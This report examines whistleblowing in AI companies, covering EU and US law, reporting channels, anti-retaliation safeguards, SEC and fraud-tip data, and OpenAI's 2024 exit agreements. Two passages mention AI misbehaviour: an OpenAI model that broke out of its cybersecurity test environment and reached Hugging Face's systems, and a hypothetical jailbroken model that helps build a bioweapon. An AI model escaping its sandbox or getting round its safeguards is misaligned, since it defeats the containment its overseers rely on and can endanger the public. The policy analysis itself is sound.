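# Whistleblowing in AI companies and the early detection of harm to safety and rights

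## Whistleblowing in AI companies: who reports, what, and to whom

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to a person or body that could act on it. In a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), this might be a researcher who tells the board that a new model failed a safety test, or a former engineer who takes documents about misuse of personal data to a regulator. Test results, incidents and arguments over whether to release a product mostly stay inside the company, so its staff may know of a danger well before outsiders do.

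Whistleblowing has no single legal definition. The Council of Europe, the body of 46 states behind the European Convention on Human Rights, defines a whistleblower as anyone who, in connection with their work, reports or reveals something that threatens or harms the public interest. The European Court of Human Rights refers to that wording but has declined to set a general definition of its own, according to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, the court's guide to its rulings. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for member states, covers a narrower range of subjects. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection, public health and personal data. Those protected include employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, former staff, and job applicants who learned something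 during recruitment. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to happen.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ people whose job is to find faults. Red-teamers, for instance, attack a model to expose its weaknesses and routinely report dangers. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that an employer can argue that such people were just doing their job and so made no protected disclosure. Ganz and Koch want statutes to expressly cover "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their job.

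### Leaks, resignations, incident reports and outside tests

A leak is the release of confidential information without permission, for any reason. An employee who gives a reporter a product's launch date has leaked but exposed no wrongdoing. Leaking and whistleblowing overlap when the confidential material reveals a danger. The European Court of Human Rights then asks whether the public interest in the material outweighs the damage to the employer and third parties. Public curiosity alone does not justify a disclosure. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues for the distinction on practical grounds. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) by hiring someone with access to them.

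Some employees resign and warn the public. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control*, published in September 2026, describes another AI researcher who quit with a warning of existential risk to humanity. Such a warning can carry weight because of who gives it, even if it contains no test result, incident or decision that an outsider could check. If it does contain one, the warning is also a public disclosure.

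Mandatory incident reporting puts the duty to report on the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, treats it separately from whistleblowing. In incident reporting, developers and users report what went wrong after release, and the authorities look for patterns. Whistleblowers matter here when the company files nothing or files something misleading.

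In outside evaluation, an independent organisation tests a developer's models or inspects its practices. The best-known example is METR, a research group that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bommasani and colleagues value such testing for its scale, diversity and independence from the developer's commercial interests. But an evaluator with privileged access generally sees only what the developer agrees to show, whereas a whistleblower can disclose information without the developer's consent. An evaluator can also become a whistleblower, and Ganz and Koch would extend whistleblower protection to the staff of evaluation organisations.

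### The three recipients

An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. The company can act faster than anyone else, because it can postpone a release or withdraw a model without proving anything in court. Most people report internally first, according to *Internal Reporting*, an overview by the business-ethics research group Ethical Systems. The EU Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

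The recipient of an internal report may have made the decision that worries the employee. As a partial remedy, Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that checks the company's risk management, answers to the board rather than to senior management, and serves as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture such a team. According to Ethical Systems, when a company punishes internal reports, the bad practice tends to get worse until somebody goes to the press or to an agency.

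A regulatory report goes to a public authority. Depending on its powers, an authority can demand documents, question staff, impose fines or order changes. Under the Directive, a person may report to the authority without trying the company first, and an authority that receives a report outside its remit must pass it to the right one. Ganz and Koch argue that protecting the reporter is of little use unless there is an agency with the power to act and enough technical expertise to judge the report.

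A public disclosure goes to the press, to legislators in open session or to the public at large. The public can complain, stop buying and press those who have power over a company, but it cannot inspect the company or order it to do anything. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. His disclosure set off a series of US federal inquiries, but it came in March 2018, sixteen months after the presidential election in which the targeting had caused most concern.

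European law treats the press as a late resort. The European Court of Human Rights expects employees to use internal channels first, unless those channels do not work, retaliation is likely, or the information concerns the essence of the employer's activity. A danger in a developer's main model would seem to fit that last exception. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, the Directive protects a public disclosure if the authorities received a report and took no appropriate action in time, or if the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the public faced an imminent or manifest danger, such as irreversible damage. The United States offers less protection, and Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure there, because doing so would have no precedent.

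LawAI points out that publishing details of a dangerous AI capability may help a criminal or a hostile state reproduce it, which is one argument for a confidential government reporting channel.

### The safeguards

In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who sent the report and keeps the name from everyone else, while in anonymous reporting even the recipient does not know. The Directive requires confidentiality but lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. It also protects anonymous reporters who are later identified. Both safeguards weaken when few people know the reported fact, because the content of the report can then reveal who wrote it. For example, if only four people saw a test result, a report about it probably came from one of them.

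Whistleblower protections ban retaliation, meaning any penalty for reporting, from dismissal to exclusion from work or loss of pay. Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. Ganz and Koch recommend that the employee first show that the report contributed to the penalty. The employer would then have to produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. Ganz and Koch also recommend presuming retaliation whenever the penalty comes within 90 days of the report.

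Equity and visas put heavy pressure on AI staff. Much of their pay comes as equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median annual pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Many staff also hold visas that depend on the job, so dismissal can mean leaving the country in the middle of a legal claim. Ganz and Koch want the law to compensate for lost equity and to grant dismissed visa holders temporary permission to stay.

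Limits on secrecy contracts protect employees who have agreed to stay silent. Non-disclosure agreements forbid employees from sharing a company's confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them from criticising the company, even with public information. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce these terms against a genuine whistleblower, but, as LawAI observes, employees cannot count on that in advance, and having signed may be enough to deter them from reporting. A statute can remove this doubt by declaring the terms void for protected reports. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

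Rewards pay whistleblowers for useful information instead of shielding them, and only a few US statutes offer substantial ones. According to the Townhall opinion column *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), the US Justice Department issued a directive on 1 October 2026 that creates new incentive programmes for whistleblowers. The directive targets fraud and other white-collar crime, so an employee worried about a dangerous but honestly described model could expect little from it.

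### Four steps to early detection

Early detection means learning of a harm or danger before it occurs, or while it is still small enough to limit. For a whistleblower to bring it about, four things must happen:

1. Someone inside notices the danger.
2. That person reports it.
3. The report reaches someone able to act.
4. The recipient acts in time.

*Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), an early theoretical account of whistleblowing, models how members of an organisation who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing decide what to do, and how those in authority react. Early detection also requires that somebody recognise the danger and that those in authority react before the damage occurs.

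Because the steps form a chain, moderate losses at each one produce a large loss overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. Insiders' reports would then avert about 24 dangers in every 100 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Most whistleblower law concerns the second step, reporting. A perfect law, under which everyone who noticed a danger reported it, would raise the figure only to about 34.

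A report can meet every legal standard and still come too late. The Directive sets deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback, but not for fixing the problem, and an authority may take three months to respond, or six where it can justify the delay. If an employee reports a problem with a model due for release next week, the authority can meet every deadline and still respond after the release. Employees also need time to verify their information, and the more carefully they check, the later the warning arrives. The European Court of Human Rights protects people whose information later proves wrong, provided that they tried, as far as possible, to check it before making it public.

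### What insiders see and what they miss

The European Commission calls whistleblowers "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest. This applies especially to AI companies, where staff work with unreleased models, read private test results and hear colleagues argue over whether those results are good enough. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), starts from the premise that the companies hold much of the technical expertise that governments need. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaigners' appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, goes further and says that employees may be the only people able to spot some dangers.

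Insiders are well placed to see some dangers, but they see less once a product is in use. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms. They also cite a 2024 index of developers' openness in which companies scored 15% on average for information about the effects of their models, the lowest of any area. The low score partly reflects reluctance to disclose, but the companies may also not know what those effects are. Staff can miss dangers inside the laboratory too. Schuett stresses that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected.

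Some kinds of harm are easier to see than others. Safety harms include injury, cyberattack and loss of control of a system. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a clear example, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people running such a test are well placed to notice the danger early.

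Rights harms include discrimination, surveillance and harm to children. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge that Facebook's advertising tools let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. A lawyer for the women who missed the advertisements said, in a remark that Katyal quotes, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." This kind of discrimination shows up only when someone compares groups of users, and the company holds the data for that comparison. An insider who made the comparison could therefore find the discrimination early.

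### Lawful danger

Many rights harms, such as discrimination in hiring, already break a law, so the usual whistleblower statutes cover reports of them. Severe safety risks often break no law, in which case statutes that protect only reports of illegal conduct do not cover reports of them.

LawAI describes a hypothetical case in which internal tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most staff at the leading US developers, protects the tester only if the release violated some law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer could release a model in breach of its published safety policy without doing anything illegal.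 The trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that whistleblower protections are limited in this way.

Other laws show that this gap can be avoided. Federal employees in the United States may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law, and Illinois and New York have similar rules for workers in general. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. A federal bill to protect AI staff who report such dangers was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights also protects reports of conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", though it gives them less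 weight than reports of crime.

The argument against a wide standard is that it replaces a fairly clear question, whether the company broke a rule, with a contested forecast. Experts disagree about how likely the gravest AI risks are, and a sincere, well-informed employee may still be wrong and harm the company by reporting. The usual answer is to protect only beliefs that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold, and to direct the most sensitive reports to a government office that can keep them secret. That seems a fair compromise for reports to regulators, but it is harder to defend for public disclosure, because nobody can take the information back.

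A good standard determines only whether an employee can safely report a danger. If no law forbids the danger, the authority that receives the report may have nothing to enforce. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-out and warned a government body. They conclude that the employee's legal protection would have been unclear. It is just as uncertain whether the government body could have stopped the test.

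## Evidence from whistleblowers in other industries

AI companies have produced too few whistleblowing cases for statistics, so estimates of how often and how soon insiders speak up have to come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Financial fraud offers much larger samples, because investigators and regulators count the tips they receive.

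### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, press reports and some academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. They preferred leaving a fact blank to guessing, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and five others had unknown education, so the share with a postgraduate degree is between 50% and 67%.

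At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. The most common subjects were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% eventually reported to an outsider. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

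Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. Four received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who reported on the company Nuclear Energy Services. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of between 43% and 57% of them.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly or wholly for moral reasons. Whistleblowers have an obvious interest in claiming moral motives, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what other people in the same position stood to gain or lose. Motives overlapped. At least a third of the whistleblowers bore a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive.

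The wrongdoing was a continuing practice in 80% of the cases. In the 19 of these with a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years, and two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. At least 67% of all the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Much of the delay in ending the wrongdoing therefore probably came before someone willing to report it found out, or after the first report, while the recipient did nothing. Whistleblower protections help least during those two periods.

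### The people missing from the sample

Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out employees who told a manager, got no answer and gave up, and those who never spoke. Beri and Baker acknowledge that every case in their sample succeeded, at least in the sense that the report had some effect. Their 87% figure therefore cannot establish that moral conviction makes people report, because silent colleagues may have had the same convictions. They collected what they could about such colleagues, but the information was too sparse to publish separately.

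The same gap probably makes fear look weaker than it is. Social pressure, the prospect of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act each affected at least 40% of the people who did report. They presumably had a stronger effect on those who did not.

Some findings hold up in samples of whistleblowers who were not selected for fame. Beri and Baker cite a 2019 British study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, in which whistleblowers also moved to more independent, external recipients with each attempt. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of whistleblowers who had sued pharmaceutical companies. These whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although the law entitled them to 15 to 25% of the money recovered. These motives are self-reported, but the whistleblowers could have admitted to a financial motive without embarrassment.

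The retaliation rate of 57 to 67% is harder to generalise. It may well overstate the risk to an ordinary employee, because a dismissal or a death threat helps to make a case famous.

### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated came to light. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

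Tips did not expose fraud especially early. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it, and those exposed by a tip had typically run just as long. Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds after seven months and surveillance after six, but each detected at most 5% of cases, far fewer than whistleblowers did.

Formal reporting channels seem to help. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a hotline or similar mechanism and 17 months in those without, with median losses of $100,000 and $150,000 respectively. Organisations with hotlines probably also have better accounts and stricter managers, so hotlines may not explain the whole six-month difference. The ACFE data also include only frauds that were eventually found, so they miss any that a whole department managed to keep secret.

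Beri and Baker distrust their own figure of 13% for anonymous whistleblowers, because journalists prefer a whistleblower with a name. But investigators in the ACFE survey, whose cases were not selected for fame, reported that 14% of tips were anonymous. The figures are not strictly comparable, since ACFE also counts tips from customers and suppliers, but they suggest that most people who report are willing to be identified to someone.

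A company can receive many internal reports without being in trouble. According to the legal-news site JD Supra, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied 15 years of anonymised records from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers. They found that companies with strong reporting systems had higher profits, fewer serious lawsuits and smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies attract more reports, but the result is still a reason not to treat a lack of reports as proof of good conduct.

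### What the SEC's programme has produced

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs a large reward programme for whistleblowers. If a person's original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay out 10 to 30% of the money it collects. Grewal (2022), then the SEC's director of enforcement, reported in *Statement in Honor of National Whistleblower Day* that by that July the programme had paid more than $1.3 billion to 278 people, whose help had led to sanctions of about $5 billion.

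The programme grew unevenly. In the 2021 fiscal year, the SEC awarded about $564 million to 108 people, more recipients than in all earlier years combined (SEC, 2022). The figures below cover the years since 2023 and come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
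| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

Tips rose by 44% over the period while enforcement actions fell by 56%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says that these counts are not the most informative measure of the agency's work, and its enforcement director says that the agency now concentrates on serious violations. Employees of large companies still have reason to notice the change. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that fewer than 7% of the stand-alone cases in 2026 were against public companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013.

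The number of tips is also a poor guide to how many people came forward. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's tips to two individuals, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 15,000 in fiscal year 2025 and under 11,000 in fiscal year 2024.

Insiders who win SEC whistleblower awards have often raised their concerns with their employer first. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that about 60% of the 2021 recipients were current or former insiders. Of those, over 75% had raised their concerns internally or knew that people in the company were already aware of the violations. That figure includes people who did not report internally because the company already knew, though it is often cited as the share who reported internally first. It is based on about 65 insiders in one year,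 all of whom won awards. JD Supra notes that the SEC no longer publishes the figure, and that the 2021 share was lower than in earlier years.

The recipient of one of the programme's largest awards, about $114 million in October 2020, had reported repeatedly inside the company before going to the SEC. That person's information prompted the investigation, and the SEC says the whistleblower suffered "serious personal and professional hardships". The SEC can also make awards without an insider, as in September 2021, when it awarded about $110 million for an analysis of publicly available information.

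### The claim that 95% of retaliation follows internal reports

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, argues that internal channels need scrutiny. As evidence, its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

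*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, reviews published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under two US federal laws on corporate fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act. Its lead author is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The decisions found illegal retaliation in 19 cases, and in 18 of those (95%) the whistleblower had reported internally. In a wider set of 102 cases, 91% of the whistleblowers had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% to both.

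Kohn and colleagues conclude that employees who report internally face higher rates of retaliation than those who report externally. Their data cannot establish this because they counted only people who suffered retaliation. If 900 employees reported internally, 100 went to a regulator, and employers punished 20% of each group, 180 of the 200 cases of retaliation (90%) would follow an internal report even though the risk was the same for both groups.

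Internal reports may still be riskier, since the employer learns of them, whereas a regulator can keep a tip secret. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Employees who have reported only to their managers have to rely on other laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

### Why shared fear matters more than average fear

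Suppose that 20 people know of a problem and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If fear halves each person's probability to 2.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. The number of people who know matters just as much. If only four people know, each with a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 19%.

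The calculation assumes that the 20 people decide independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they answer to the same managers and hear the same stories about the last person who complained. Suppose that in half of all companies each employee has a 10% chance of reporting, while in the other half everyone is too afraid to report. Each employee's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 64% to 44%. If all 20 always make the same decision, the chance is 5%, the same as if only one person knew.

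A company that punishes one employee for speaking up can make all its employees less willing to report problems. Telling more staff about a problem then does little to make a report more likely if they share the same fear. Each person may also assume that somebody else has already reported it. However, one person's report can encourage colleagues to confirm it, which makes the warning more credible, but this only helps if someone makes the first report.

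### False reports

Encouraging people to speak up brings in mistaken and malicious reports along with true ones. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Tips that earned no award were not necessarily false, since awards require a large sanction and can arrive years after the tip. But the SEC has to read every tip, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that it does so with a team of only 30 to 50 people.

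AI is adding to the number of whistleblower claims. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports that people are using it to search public data for possible cases under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. Experts warn that the increase in claims exposes more companies to false allegations. Lawyers for whistleblowers are more hopeful and say that the surge of AI-assisted tips may eventually produce "compelling" cases, according to Jarvis (2026) in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*.

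Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators fined companies on false tips, companies would expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. Regulators avoid this if they reliably reject false tips. The argument is sound as far as deterrence goes, but an urgent warning is of little use if it waits behind several thousand other reports. Even when the regulator dismisses a false accusation, the company has to go through an investigation and the accused staff spend time under suspicion.

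The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. That sanction protects the award process but does little against someone who sends thousands of useless tips and never claims an award.

### The dispute over rewards

Stephen Kohn, who heads the National Whistleblower Center, told ProMarket that corruption will flourish if detection depends on "nice people having high moral values". ProMarket cites a 2008 analysis by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that whistleblowers often stand to lose much more than they gain. On this view, a reward compensates people for a loss they can expect. Beri and Baker agree, and cite Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report. Their own cases provide little evidence on this question, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure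 that could have paid them.

One objection to paying whistleblowers is that it weakens the moral motive most of them seem to have. The experiments that Wallmeier reviewed conflict on this point. Rewards may also encourage people to wait, since an award is a share of the sanction and sanctions tend to grow with the damage. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025. Rewards could also draw reports away from the company, which can usually act sooner than a regulator. The SEC lets people report to it directly but considers a larger award for those who also used internal channels.

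Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warnings that people will be less likely to speak up if the SEC keeps denying awards. Payments fell from $255 million in 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, yet the number of tips barely changed the year after. This is weak evidence against the warnings, because two people sent so many of the tips and because news of smaller awards may take years to affect behaviour.

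Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, possibly more than the SEC's 30%, because AI staff may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. The reward must stay below the sanction, or an employee and a company could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit. Beri and Baker also suggest introducing the programme gradually, since a very generous one might make companies more resistant to other rules, such as audits. So far, neither California's protections for AI staff nor the proposed US federal law includes rewards.

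### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fraud is illegal, and it usually leaves records that an investigator can check. A scheme like the SEC's pays rewards only when a case leads to a sanction, so it would not reward someone for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Beri and Baker add that staff may not know whether they have reasonable grounds to believe that a system is high-risk before anyone has used it. They propose a service that could advise potential whistleblowers on their position.

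Late detection can also do more lasting harm in AI than in accounting. A court may recover some of the money lost in a year-long fraud, but nobody can take back the weights of a dangerous model once a developer publishes them. A hotline that exposed problems after 11 months instead of 17 would be a success against accounting fraud but could still be too slow to be useful in an AI company.

The AI industry is small and close-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job. Beri and Baker expect serious social consequences for whistleblowers for this reason. However, AI researchers are in demand, and someone whom several companies want to hire has less to fear from dismissal, provided that the other companies do not hold the report against them.

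Insiders may matter more for detecting problems in an unreleased AI model than for detecting fraud. Customers and suppliers sent nearly a third of the tips in ACFE's fraud data, but an unreleased model has no customers and leaves no public data for outsiders to analyse. Perhaps only a small team knows of a bad test result, whereas the median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees.

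The SEC's experience applies best where AI rules resemble financial ones. Beri and Baker give the example of US export controls on AI chips, which smugglers break by shipping chips to China. A supplier's employee who sees a false destination on an invoice has a clear violation to report, documents to support it and an authority that can impose a penalty.

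## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter on a right to warn

OpenAI staff who raised safety concerns in 2024 could seldom point to a broken law. The company also required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. It was not clear at the time what either man had leaked.

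Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* recounts that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security and received a formal warning from human resources after he took his concerns to the board. He said the company later told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He also said that the alleged leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers to get their views, that this was common practice at OpenAI, and that the document contained no sensitive information. NDTV reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not the reason he lost his job.

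Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he took a memo to the board and that the company objected to a document he had shared. They disagree about which led to his dismissal. Both may have contributed, since managers annoyed by a memo may look harder for a breach of the rules. Under the test Ganz and Koch recommend, if he showed that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the document alone.

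If his account is right, the internal report reached the board and led it to press management about security. He was penalized afterwards, where his colleagues could see it.

### What departing staff had to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, also left in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he risked losing vested equity (company shares he had already earned) worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

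Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He had risked the money for the right to give opinions and discuss public facts, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen inside the company.

The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements became public on 17 May 2024, the same week that two leaders of its work on controlling highly capable AI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described an agreement that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Five days later the news site Vox published a second report, based on leaked company documents. The terms depended on three kinds of document used together.

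| Document | Main terms | Signed for OpenAI by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the company that holds staff equity | Vested equity lapses unless the leaver signs a release within 60 days; the company may cancel the equity of anyone it dismisses and decides who may sell | Sam Altman, chief executive, in April 2023 |
| Separation letter | The leaver must sign within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, head of personnel |
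| Exit agreement | Lifelong ban on criticism; secrecy about the agreement itself | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Companies usually offer something new, such as severance pay, in exchange for such a promise. OpenAI offered only the equity that the departing employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

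The deadlines made it hard to get legal advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when former employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. Without those sales, he might have had to wait years to get any money from his equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

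### Why an unenforced clause deters

OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat could persuade people to sign without being carried out. Suppose a departing employee with $2 million in vested equity sees a 5% chance that the company would cancel it if he spoke out. His expected loss from speaking out is $100,000, while almost all the benefit of his warning goes to other people. Anyone who had signed also faced unlimited liability for damage that a breach caused OpenAI.

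A lawyer might have told him that the clause would fail in court. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' collective rights, severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements. But IT Brew (2024) points out that the decision does not cover supervisors and the reach of such clauses is often unclear, and few people would risk most of their savings on a legal question that uncertain.

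The secrecy term also misled outsiders, who could take silence as a sign that former staff had nothing to criticise. Suppose 30% of the people who leave a reckless company would criticise it, against 5% of those who leave a careful one. Ten leavers are then about 21 times as likely to all stay silent at the careful company (0.95^10 ≈ 60%) as at the reckless one (0.70^10 ≈ 3%), so their silence is good evidence that the company is careful. If exit agreements cut both rates by 90%, to 3% and 0.5%, ten leavers are only about 1.3 times as likely to all stay silent at the careful company (95% against 74%), and the public can learn almost nothing from their silence.

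*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that tried to list who might be under the agreements, drew a reply from a former employee who had signed one and had since joined METR. This person had assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting a decision. Three other pressures had mattered more: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a developer can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and the wish to be seen as a neutral expert. One recollection cannot settle how much the clause deterred others, but it is a reason to doubt that removing the clause alone would make staff speak freely.

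### The steps the agreements blocked

The agreements did not affect the first of the four steps to early detection, since staff could notice dangers as easily as before. They mainly blocked public disclosure by former employees, which is part of the second step, reporting. They affected internal reports less directly. The exit agreement did not apply to current staff, but the company could cancel the equity of anyone it dismissed, so an employee whose internal report angered management could lose past pay as well as a job.

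The agreements may also have weakened the third step, in which a report reaches someone able to act. The forum post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list included staff of government AI safety institutes and outside evaluators, several of whom later said they were under no such agreement. An official or evaluator who could not legally criticise OpenAI would have been a poor recipient for a warning about it. The post also described one clause as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the clause was meant only to stop departing employees from taking the company's business relationships.

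Nobody has identified a specific danger that the agreements kept hidden. This is weak evidence that there was none, because staff whom OpenAI released from the ban on criticism still could not disclose confidential test results.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Altman apologised on 18 May, a day after the first report. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Kwon told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then pointed to Altman's signature on the incorporation documents and asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew.

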